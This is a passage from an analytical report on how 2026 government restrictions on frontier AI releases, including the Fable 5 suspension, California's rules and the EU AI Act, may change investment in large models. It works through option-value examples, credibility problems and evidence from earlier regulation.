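California is considering rules that would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state write the baseline standards itself and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and prove that they can shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Two laws already signed would create a framework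 for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors. The auditors would still need tests that a developer can't pass just by training for them.

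## How can a restriction change investment in large models?

A developer starts paying for a large model long before it knows which rules will apply at launch. A restriction on one model can therefore affect investment in the next by changing which rules developers and their backers expect.

A restriction can reduce investment by lowering expected revenue, because it delays sales or shuts out customers. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $15 billion after running costs, and a new rule cuts this to $12 billion. The developer would still pay for a $10 billion training run, but no longer for a $13 billion one.

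Policy uncertainty may lead a developer to postpone a training run that looks profitable on average, because it wants to see what the government does first. Officials could recover some of this investment by stating the rule clearly, even if they don't relax it.

Compliance costs burden small developers most because much of the cost is the same for every developer. Suppose testing, lawyers and secure facilities cost $50 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, compliance would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year. Investors might then put the same amount of money into fewer companies, which would reduce the number of developers without reducing total investment.

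Restrictions also create compliance work for customers. After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every piece of software that might call a frontier model, check whether foreign staff could reach it, and record when they cut off access and what they used instead. A bank can handle that work, but a ten-person company may prefer a weaker model that no government is likely to restrict.

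*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare start-ups most of the fixed costs of compliance, as the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 does, although companies may keep their revenue just below the threshold.

### When waiting beats investing

A common rule is to invest if the expected value is greater than the cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why this rule fails when a firm can't get its money back and could learn something by waiting. As in the example of the dam and the valley, a firm that builds today loses the option value of waiting, and it should count that loss as a cost. Unlike in that example, a developer considers only its own profits.

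Suppose a training run costs $10 billion. The model will be worth $16 billion if the government leaves it unrestricted and $6 billion if the government restricts it. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the developer will find out in a year which one will happen.

If it invests now, the expected profit in billions is:

½ × 16 + ½ × 6 − 10 = 1

If it waits, it will train the model only if the news is good. With a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth:

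½ × (16 − 10) / 1.10 ≈ 2.7

So the developer waits, although the run is profitable on average. Half the time it then never trains the model at all.

This assumes that the $16 billion will still be there in a year. If rivals would launch competing models in the meantime and cut the good outcome to $11 billion, waiting is worth only ½ × 1 / 1.10, or about $0.45 billion, and the developer invests at once. Waiting is better only if the good outcome stays above $12.2 billion, which means the delay reduces it by less than $3.8 billion. A frontier developer would probably lose more than that, given how fast models improve, so uncertainty should deter it less than the theory might suggest. But if its rivals face the same uncertainty and also wait, it loses less by waiting. Uncertainty that affects a whole industry can therefore hold back more investment than uncertainty that affects one company.

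Developers can also commit only part of the money at first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this theory to companies adopting AI, adds the option of a low-cost pilot project from which the company can learn before it commits. In the example with rivals, suppose the developer could spend $0.5 billion now on small test runs and reserved chips, which would let it move quickly later and keep the good outcome at $14 billion. This option is worth ½ × 4 / 1.10 − 0.5, or about $1.3 billion, which is more than the value of either investing everything now or waiting. Uncertainty might then lead developers to take smaller steps and sign shorter contracts before it leads them to cancel models.

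Waiting has no such value if the developer won't learn anything by it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cautions that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the firm will have a meaningful choice later. If officials decide case by case and never settle on a rule, another year may leave a developer just as unsure. It would still expect lower revenue, but it would have no reason to postpone investing.

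*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for uncertainty about how much work a given amount of computing power will automate, which can reduce AI investment according to its documentation. Because this uncertainty doesn't come from policy, an evaluator who sees a developer hesitate to invest can't assume that a restriction is the reason.

### Do frontier models earn their money in a few months?

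Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the White House's science office, made the best-known argument that the 2026 restrictions endangered investment. He published his essay, *What Should Be Done* (2026), at the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline and GPT-5.6 was open only to approved companies. He wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to win approval.

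In a passage that Willison (2026) reprinted, Ball argued that developers recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens this period of high earnings. Ball also argued that the companies building data centres count on selling AI services to practically the whole world, and that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies the government allows as customers.

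If the first premise is right, even short delays are expensive. Suppose a model's weekly profit would fall steadily from its launch to zero over 26 weeks as rivals improve. Losing the first three weeks to a delay would remove 12% of the selling period but 22% of the profit. This assumes that rivals keep improving during the delay. If the government delays every developer equally, the profitable period starts later but need not be shorter. That may be why Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, won't slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

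Spending data only partly support the premise. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* uses records from businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, a financial software company. In the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) that these businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of what they paid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger share, 23% of spending on OpenAI's models, but most of the money paid to each company went to its other models. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a separate breakdown of July spending, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%, Fable 5 for 8%, and Opus 4.6, two versions behind Opus 4.8, still accounted for almost 7%.

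However, Fable 5 is a poor test because it cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and the suspension had interrupted its launch. The Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration. The government's own measures may therefore have lowered the figures that seem to contradict Ball.

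Other evidence supports Ball. The same article credits the launch of GPT-5.6 with reviving OpenAI's sales, and reports that Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 within weeks of its release in late July. New models can therefore bring in money quickly, even if they aren't the most powerful. Prices are also falling, as his account predicts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, partly because developers cut prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models.

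These figures measure spending, but Ball's premise is about profit. An old model could bring in a lot of revenue and very little profit. Settling the question would require data on a single model's profits from launch to retirement, which developers don't publish.

The suspension did not stop Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison collected. The Financial Times reported that growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's action, and then rebounded. A three-week delay can be costly and still leave a developer able to pay for its next model.

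### Do data centres need a worldwide market?

Ball's claim that a short list of approved customers can't replace an open market is better supported. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year. The top 1% of spenders do provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). But 1% of the 70,000 companies Ramp tracks is 700 companies, several times as many as the government approved for Mythos 5 in June.

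Data centres also make financial sense only if developers' revenue grows far beyond today's level. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

It is harder to say how much of that growth has to come from abroad. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes the prospectus's warning that new rules on dealings with China could narrow Anthropic's market and limit where it offers its models. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that, during the June suspension, leaders in Europe and Canada worried that American rules could cut off their countries' projects without warning. If they act on that worry, American developers could lose foreign customers even after a restriction ends. This part of the premise is plausible, but none of this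 evidence shows what share of data-centre construction depends on foreign sales.

Even if both premises hold, investment falls only if people expect restrictions to last or recur. A data centre takes years to build and runs for many more, so three weeks without one model hardly changes what it will earn. In *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*, Kantrowitz (2026) reports that the consensus at an industry summit in San Francisco during the suspension was that AI spending would keep rising. The speakers included OpenAI's president, who was unlikely to say otherwise, but the forecast also makes sense if the speakers expected the models to come back.

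Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of Ball's essay, also predicted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the White House would let the models through after some delay because blocking them would hurt too much. He was proved right within about ten days. The dependence on a wide market that worried Ball also gives governments a reason to keep such restrictions short.

Developers would still have some use for data centres under a long limit on releases, because they also need computing power for research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI build better AI. But investors will fund that research only if they expect to sell the results.

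### How restrictions could raise investment

A predictable rule can attract investment by replacing an unknown risk with a known cost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a $10 billion judgment, an expected loss of $200 million. It would be willing to pay $100 million for certification, and its investors would no longer have to worry about the judgment. But victims might have to bear the loss instead, and the developer would have less reason to prevent misuse beyond what the certificate requires.

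Safety rules may also prevent harsher restrictions later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that regulatory uncertainty can affect the pace of innovation, but so can a public backlash against harms that nobody prevented. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 billion to the cost of the $10 billion training run but lowers the chance of a later restriction from 50% to 5%. Investing now is then worth $4.5 billion and waiting is worth about $4.3 billion, so the developer that would have waited a year without the rule starts at once.

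Customers and insurers might respond similarly. An insurer can't easily price cover for damage by an AI model if every developer tests its models differently, but common tests would let it compare them. A hospital that can buy this insurance is more likely to buy the model. Investors don't always react badly to caution. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But this was one company's voluntary decision, and a share price can rise for many reasons.

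Restrictions can also help large developers by keeping competitors out. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slowing AI progress may be a sincere goal but would also help the leading laboratories strategically, by giving them time to deal with imbalances that rapid advances have created. Investors may put more money into an established developer if they expect it to face less competition, but customers could then pay higher prices for models that improve more slowly.

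A restriction sometimes redirects investment without reducing it. A developer that can't release a model for a month may spend more on safeguards, or on products for customers who still have access. Investors may prefer open-weight models, which the White House's August framework exempts. Total investment could then stay the same while its effect on safety became much better or worse.

### Why a strict rule can deter less than a mild one

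Suppose a country has a strict rule that always reduces the value of a certain model from $16 billion to $12 billion, and everyone knows this in advance. A developer that invests $10 billion in the model now makes a profit of $2 billion. Waiting a year would reduce the profit to about $1.8 billion, so the developer invests at once.

In another country, there is a 20% chance that the government will impose a restriction costing the developer $10 billion. Otherwise it will leave models alone. The average cost is $2 billion, half that of the strict rule. Investing now is worth $4 billion and waiting is worth about $4.4 billion, so the developer waits. It is better off than under the strict rule, but it invests later, and there is a 20% chance that it never invests.

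This result has limits. A predictable rule that cost more than $6 billion would stop the run completely. The advantage of waiting is also small in the second country, and it disappears if waiting would let rivals take more than $0.5 billion of the good outcome. Unpredictability matters most for investors who can wait, such as those paying for a power station or a new data centre.

The June suspension was close to the second case. According to Fortune (2026), dozens of security executives signed a letter criticising it, and one of them, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding. Mowshowitz had drawn a similar distinction in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, when the White House was still considering whether to review models. He supported reviewing the leading laboratories' biggest models before release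 if the procedures were formal and hard to abuse, but feared that the government would improvise.

Uncertainty can also slow investment by making it harder to raise money. After the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%. It expected disclosure to cause more of the delay than lost customers would, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators would examine that part of the prospectus closely.

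Customers seem to have worried less. Zhao's *AI商业模式遭冲击*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times reporting, says that by August analysts and investors were saying that fears of further limits on Fable had faded and that price and performance mattered more to customers. This is weak evidence that developers feel safe, because a developer can't undo a $10 billion training run, whereas a customer can change models next month.

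### Why developers may not believe a promise of restraint

A government could try to remove the uncertainty by promising not to restrict new models. Officials will readily make this promise before the training run because they want the developer to invest. Once the developer has spent the $10 billion, it will keep selling the model even if it is restricted, because earning $6 billion is better than earning nothing. Officials will then be tempted to break the promise in response to an alarm, since they can restrict the model without losing it. A developer that expects this will not train the model.

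The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977 and called it time inconsistency. One of their examples was patents, which encourage people to invent things. Once the inventions exist, a government would like to cancel the patents. Governments mostly resist, partly because they want more inventions. A government that wants more AI models has the same reason to keep its word, but the official who has to respond to an alarm may leave office before the lost investment becomes visible.

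When a technology is dangerous, officials may also be right to break a promise never to intervene. Few people would want them to leave a model on sale while attackers were using it to shut down hospitals. Developers know this, so they find such a promise hard to believe even when officials make it sincerely.

The June executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing was a weak commitment, because it left the Commerce Department's export powers untouched and a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Ball wrote that he had warned, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would really be compulsory.

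Governments have often made promises more credible by giving decisions to an independent agency, as they do with interest rates. That became harder in the United States in the same month, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ben Rossen's conclusion that Congress could no longer protect the leaders of an AI commission from dismissal if it had power to license training runs or order pauses. Experts inside the government have little protection either. Ball wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute.

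Ball proposes that elected officials decide how safe a model must be, and that private technical bodies supervised by the government determine whether a model meets that standard. This would make the technical judgement more predictable, but the president could still restrict a certified model through export controls unless Congress limited that power.

Governments can more credibly promise a procedure than an outcome. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons that a court can review, and include a sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless it is renewed. It could also require compensation when a review finds that a restriction was unjustified. In the original example with even odds, a payment of $4 billion would raise the restricted outcome from $6 billion to $10 billion. Investing now would then be worth $3 billion, more than the $2.7 billion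 from waiting, so the developer would go ahead. But if the government had to compensate developers for justified restrictions too, taxpayers would be insuring them against the consequences of building dangerous models.

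## What has happened to investment after restrictions?

Investment in AI kept rising after the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, but it was already rising quickly, so that alone proves little. The figures from 2026 make a large effect on Anthropic unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one. More precise estimates exist for older rules in other fields, but those rules mostly affected very different companies.

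### Share prices around June 12 and June 30

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic after the US stock markets had closed for the weekend, so most investors could not react until Monday, June 15. The Nasdaq composite index rose 3.1% that day. According to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/15/2026* (2026), the United States and Iran had just reached a tentative deal to resume oil flows, and AI shares rallied along with the rest of the market. AI shares might have risen more without the suspension, but nobody could detect a small effect on a day when the market rose 3% for another reason.

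The effect of ending the controls is no easier to study, because other news was also moving share prices. On June 29, the day before Lutnick withdrew the controls, the Nasdaq 100 gained 2.25%. Barchart credited strength in technology shares and a promise by the United States and Iran to stop attacking each other. On June 22, while the controls were still in force, Alphabet fell 6% and SpaceX more than 10% during trading. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) blamed worries about AI spending. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, was also leaving Alphabet for Anthropic, whose best model was still offline.

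A more basic problem is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in June. SpaceX, which owns xAI, began trading on June 12 itself, so it had no earlier prices from which an event study could estimate how its shares would normally move.

The price of a thinly traded contract that tracks Anthropic's value did fall, as expected, by about 3.7%, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*. The same percentage fall in the company's May valuation of $965 billion would be a loss of about $36 billion. At its May rate of sales, Anthropic would have taken in only about $2.5 billion from all its products during the 19-day suspension. So if the fall reflected the general view among investors, they must have expected the government to impose another suspension, or customers to leave for good. But a price set by a few traders is weak evidence of that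 view.

Analysts were more pessimistic than the market. The Miami Herald reported that Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities called the episode an "obvious disruptive risk to the entire AI growth story". Froman wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the episode could have serious implications for AI investment, which depends on the assumption of rapid adoption. The risk-analysis firm RANE thought limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. These are predictions by informed people, and none includes a measurement.

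### Funding rounds and computing contracts

Anthropic kept signing large contracts after the suspension began, which suggests that the suspension did not frighten off its partners. Before it, in April, Anthropic (2026) had announced a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and in May it agreed to use more than 300 megawatts at a SpaceX data centre, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported. On June 22, ten days into the suspension, the memory-chip maker Micron (2026) announced a supply agreement with Anthropic and an investment in the company. A month later, the chip designer AMD (2026) promised chips for up to 2 gigawatts and an investment of up to $5 billion. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that in late August Anthropic signed a $45 billion lease on a 460-megawatt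 building in West Virginia.

The June and July announcements are weaker evidence than they look. Companies negotiate such contracts for months, so Micron and AMD may have decided before June 12. Micron also joined a funding round whose price was set before the suspension. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* reports that neither company disclosed how much money was involved. Still, either Micron or AMD could have postponed its announcement, and Micron went ahead at an awkward time.

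Google and Microsoft had also been in talks to rent capacity at the West Virginia site that Anthropic leased. If Anthropic had decided against the lease for fear of another suspension, one of them would presumably have taken the building. When buyers are competing for data centres, a restriction on one developer can change who uses the capacity without changing how much gets built.

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which was above the range it had told investors to expect and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That valuation was 55% higher than in May. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

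FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the company's forecasts from before and after the suspension began. The central estimates barely changed. FutureSearch expected Anthropic to list in mid-to-late December both times, and its estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion for unrelated reasons. However, the low end of its valuation range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls.

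Anthropic listed about a month earlier, and at a higher value, than FutureSearch had forecast even before the suspension. But the forecast shows how a restriction could affect investment without changing the most likely outcome. Shareholders gain from good outcomes, so they may accept a slightly worse bad one. A bank that lends for a data centre earns the same interest however well the developer does, so it cares mostly about bad outcomes and might charge more interest.

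### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic named the June controls in its prospectus and warned that the government could take similar measures again. These could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to a Reuters report carried in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warned of "material revenue losses", but this seems to concern a different dispute, in which the president told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic thought this dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

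The prospectus also mentions "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to the company's views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Zhou found a warning that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. Companies disclose such risks partly because shareholders can sue if management conceals them. These passages show that Anthropic's lawyers considered another suspension possible, but not how likely they thought it was or what it would cost.

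Anthropic's accounts are more useful. On November 2 the company amended its prospectus to add results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers these results in detail. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Operating result | Days without Fable 5 after launch |
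|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion | Not yet launched |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) | +$1.0 billion | 18 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) | −$0.6 billion | 1 at most |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and its operating profit turned into a loss. The government's suspension of Fable 5, the company's best model, that summer probably explains neither change. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, and Fable 5 was on sale for almost all of the third.

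Lost sales in June would make third-quarter growth look better. If the suspension cost Anthropic $500 million in June, second-quarter revenue would have been $12.1 billion without it, and the rise to $17.0 billion in the third quarter would have been 41% instead of 47%. The suspension can explain the slowdown only if it drove customers away for months afterwards. The Financial Times reported that growth rebounded after June, which makes that less likely.

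There were other reasons for Anthropic's slower growth. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters. No company can keep more than doubling its sales every three months for long. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and on $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

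### The fall in AI shares that autumn

AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026, but the timing doesn't point to the suspension as the cause. The Nasdaq composite set a record in October, more than three months after the government lifted the controls, and had fallen about 12% by November 5 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). The last worry is a form of policy uncertainty, but it is more about permits and electricity than model releases.

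If fear of another suspension had caused the fall, Anthropic should have done especially badly, because it had already suffered one. Yet its shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day, while American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A first-day rise of that size is about normal, because banks usually price new shares a little low. By the economist Jay Ritter's count, newly listed American shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980. The offer price is better evidence of demand, because investors paid more than Anthropic had asked for even though the market was falling.

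### Has the EU AI Act reduced investment in Europe?

Nobody has yet produced a convincing estimate of how restrictions have affected investment. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine those developers for another year. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU. An investor can't escape it by backing an American developer that wants European customers.

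Europe was already falling further behind the United States in AI funding before the EU's AI Act passed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that private AI investment rose by about 22% in the United States in 2023 and fell by about 14% in the EU and Britain combined. EU negotiators did not agree on the law until December 2023. Investors may have reacted to earlier drafts, which had been public since 2021, but it is harder to attribute the whole decline to the drafts because the figure includes Britain, which was not going to adopt the Act.

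Most of the evidence is what companies say. The German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups and 15 venture-capital firms in 2022 for its *AI Act Impact Survey*. About 16% of the start-ups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU, and 11 of the 15 investors expected the Act to make European start-ups less competitive. Founders who consider leaving may well stay. The respondents also stood to benefit from a weaker law, and they answered two years before it took effect.

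In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, asked the EU to postpone much of the AI Act for two years. Two months later ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In June 2026 Mistral was in talks at a valuation of €20 billion, according to the Miami Herald. ASML's objections to the Act may be sincere, but the Act did not stop the company from making Europe's most prominent investment in a developer covered by it.

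The dates of delayed launches are easier to verify. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, because the Irish data-protection authority had questions about privacy. Apple's AI features for the iPhone came to the EU about five months after their American launch, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In 2024, Meta kept a model that handles both images and text out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was about using Europeans' personal data for training.

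European users did wait, but these launches all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the companies or regulators mostly cited other laws. Counting the delays as effects of the AI Act would wrongly include the effects of privacy and competition rules that would exist anyway. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulation for delays that could have other causes, such as a product not being ready in 24 languages.

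### Policy uncertainty and capital spending

Economists have studied policy uncertainty across the whole economy for much longer. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced an index based on how many articles in ten large American newspapers mentioned the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. In American data since 1985, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was usually followed by a fall of about 6% in total investment and 0.35% in employment within about three years. Firms that earned more of their revenue from government contracts cut their investment more, which suggests that policy was at least part of the cause.

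*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) applied the same index to the quarterly accounts of listed American firms from 1987 to 2013. When the index doubled, firms invested about 8.7% less than average, and the effect lasted for up to eight quarters. It was stronger for firms whose investments were hard to reverse, as the theory of postponed investment predicts.

Recessions make both politicians and investors nervous, so a fall in investment may not be caused by policy. Gulen and Ion dealt with this by removing the part of the American policy uncertainty index that moved together with Canada's, because the two countries have different governments but face most of the same economic shocks. This helps, but it can't remove the effect of a purely American economic shock that also increases newspaper coverage of policy uncertainty.

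If the June suspension doubled the policy uncertainty that AI developers face, and they responded like the average firm in Gulen and Ion's sample, a developer planning to spend $50 billion in a year would spend about $4.4 billion less. The effect would be larger because investment in data centres is hard to reverse, but this would be at least partly offset because frontier developers have more to lose by waiting than most firms in the sample.

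Recent history also suggests that the average is a poor guide to the largest technology companies. They sharply increased their spending on data centres in 2025, even though the American index reached one of its highest levels ever that April, during the dispute over tariffs. They might have spent even more in a calmer year.

### Start-ups and apps after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), they found that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%.

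These are big effects, but the data cover only about four months under the law. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. Others may have moved money from European to American start-ups, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. Both European and American start-ups raised record amounts in 2021, so the boom doesn't show whether the gap closed.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half over the following quarters. The paper also uses a model of the market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The loss is large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular,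 so a market with half as many new apps also has fewer hits.

The data cover only about a year and a half after the law began, so the long-run estimate depends on the study's own model. The study also had no unaffected app store for comparison, and Google was removing bad apps in the same years. The findings have limited direct relevance to frontier developers. An app can cost a few thousand dollars to make, so a new legal duty can easily be enough reason to drop it, whereas a developer that has spent billions on a model will pay the legal costs and continue. The apps are more like the products that thousands of small companies build on top of frontier models.

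The same law also changed which suppliers companies used. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined the outside technology firms that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. An evaluator who stopped measuring in June 2018 would not have seen that most of the effect was temporary.

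### Size thresholds and innovation in France

French firms face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study patenting, with firm records mostly from the 1990s and 2000s. Firms just below 50 employees were noticeably less likely to innovate than the general pattern across firm sizes would predict. When demand for their products rose, they also responded with fewer new patents than firms of other sizes, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

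The economists then fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across France by 5 to 6%, similar to the effect of a tax of about 2.5% on profits. The loss was mostly in small improvements, because a firm with an idea good enough to make it much bigger has little reason to stop at 49 employees.

The threshold had existed for decades, so this estimate is of a lasting effect, unlike those in the studies of the privacy law. The effect should also appear at AI companies close to a threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue at which most of California's SB 53 begins to apply. A developer earning $480 million might hold back to stay below it. Anthropic, with $17 billion in revenue in a single quarter, is too large to do that, and the finding about small improvements suggests that a developer expecting to become that large wouldn't hold back either.

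### Who goes first with a new medical device?

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined several decades of American approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and coronary stents. The first company to bring a new type of device to the regulator waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed. Stern estimated that this delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

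Technical novelty explained little of why the first devices took longer to approve. Approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines on how it would judge a type of device. Small firms were also less likely to go first. Stern did not show that guidelines brought small firms in earlier, but if going first is expensive because nobody knows the rules, clear rules should be most helpful to the firms that can least afford a delay.

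This is probably the most relevant older study for frontier models, because a regulator reviewed each product and the first applicant had to find out what the regulator wanted. Fable 5 was the first model of its class on general sale, and its developer had no published standard to meet. The effect sizes won't carry over, though. By METR's estimate, leading models' time horizon would double twice during a 7.2-month delay, so a frontier developer's loss would be far more than 7% of its costs. And the large developers that can afford to go first are nearly the only ones able to build such models anyway.

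### Level, timing and concentration

The June suspension probably changed total AI investment very little. One reason is that a modest loss of value hardly limits how much a company as valuable as Anthropic can invest. If the suspension lowered its November valuation by 5%, Anthropic had to sell about 5.4% of the company instead of 5.1% to raise $81.3 billion. Its existing shareholders would have lost a lot of money, but the company could still buy the same number of chips. A permanent or frequently repeated restriction would matter more. The French estimate suggests a loss of several percent even from rules that firms have known about for decades.

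Evidence of postponed investment is harder to interpret. Theory predicts that a nervous developer will sign shorter contracts, and Anthropic did spend $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the quarter after the suspension. But it was also committing to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone grew by $6.8 billion in the week between the two versions of its prospectus, according to Rijo. A company that wanted to keep its options open would be unlikely to do this, so a shortage of capacity better explains the short-term spending. If developers respond as slowly as the firms that Gulen and Ion studied, though, some effect could still appear as late as mid-2028.

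The strongest evidence is that rules change which companies receive investment. Young European ventures lost funding after the privacy law while Google and Facebook gained ground, and small device makers let larger ones move first. These rules imposed costs on every company, but large companies could bear them more easily. The June order applied only to the market leader, which could instead shift investment away from it. On the first trading day after the order, shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose 33%, the Miami Herald reported, although Zhipu had also just released a new open-weight model. A general testing requirement is therefore likely to concentrate investment in a few developers unless it exempts small ones, while sudden orders against the market leader may spread investment among its rivals.

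## Does restricted activity move elsewhere?

People who lose access to a model may give up the task they used it for, but they may also switch to another model, get around the restriction, or wait for it to end. Displacement reduces what a restriction achieves:

net reduction in risk = direct reduction − risk that moves

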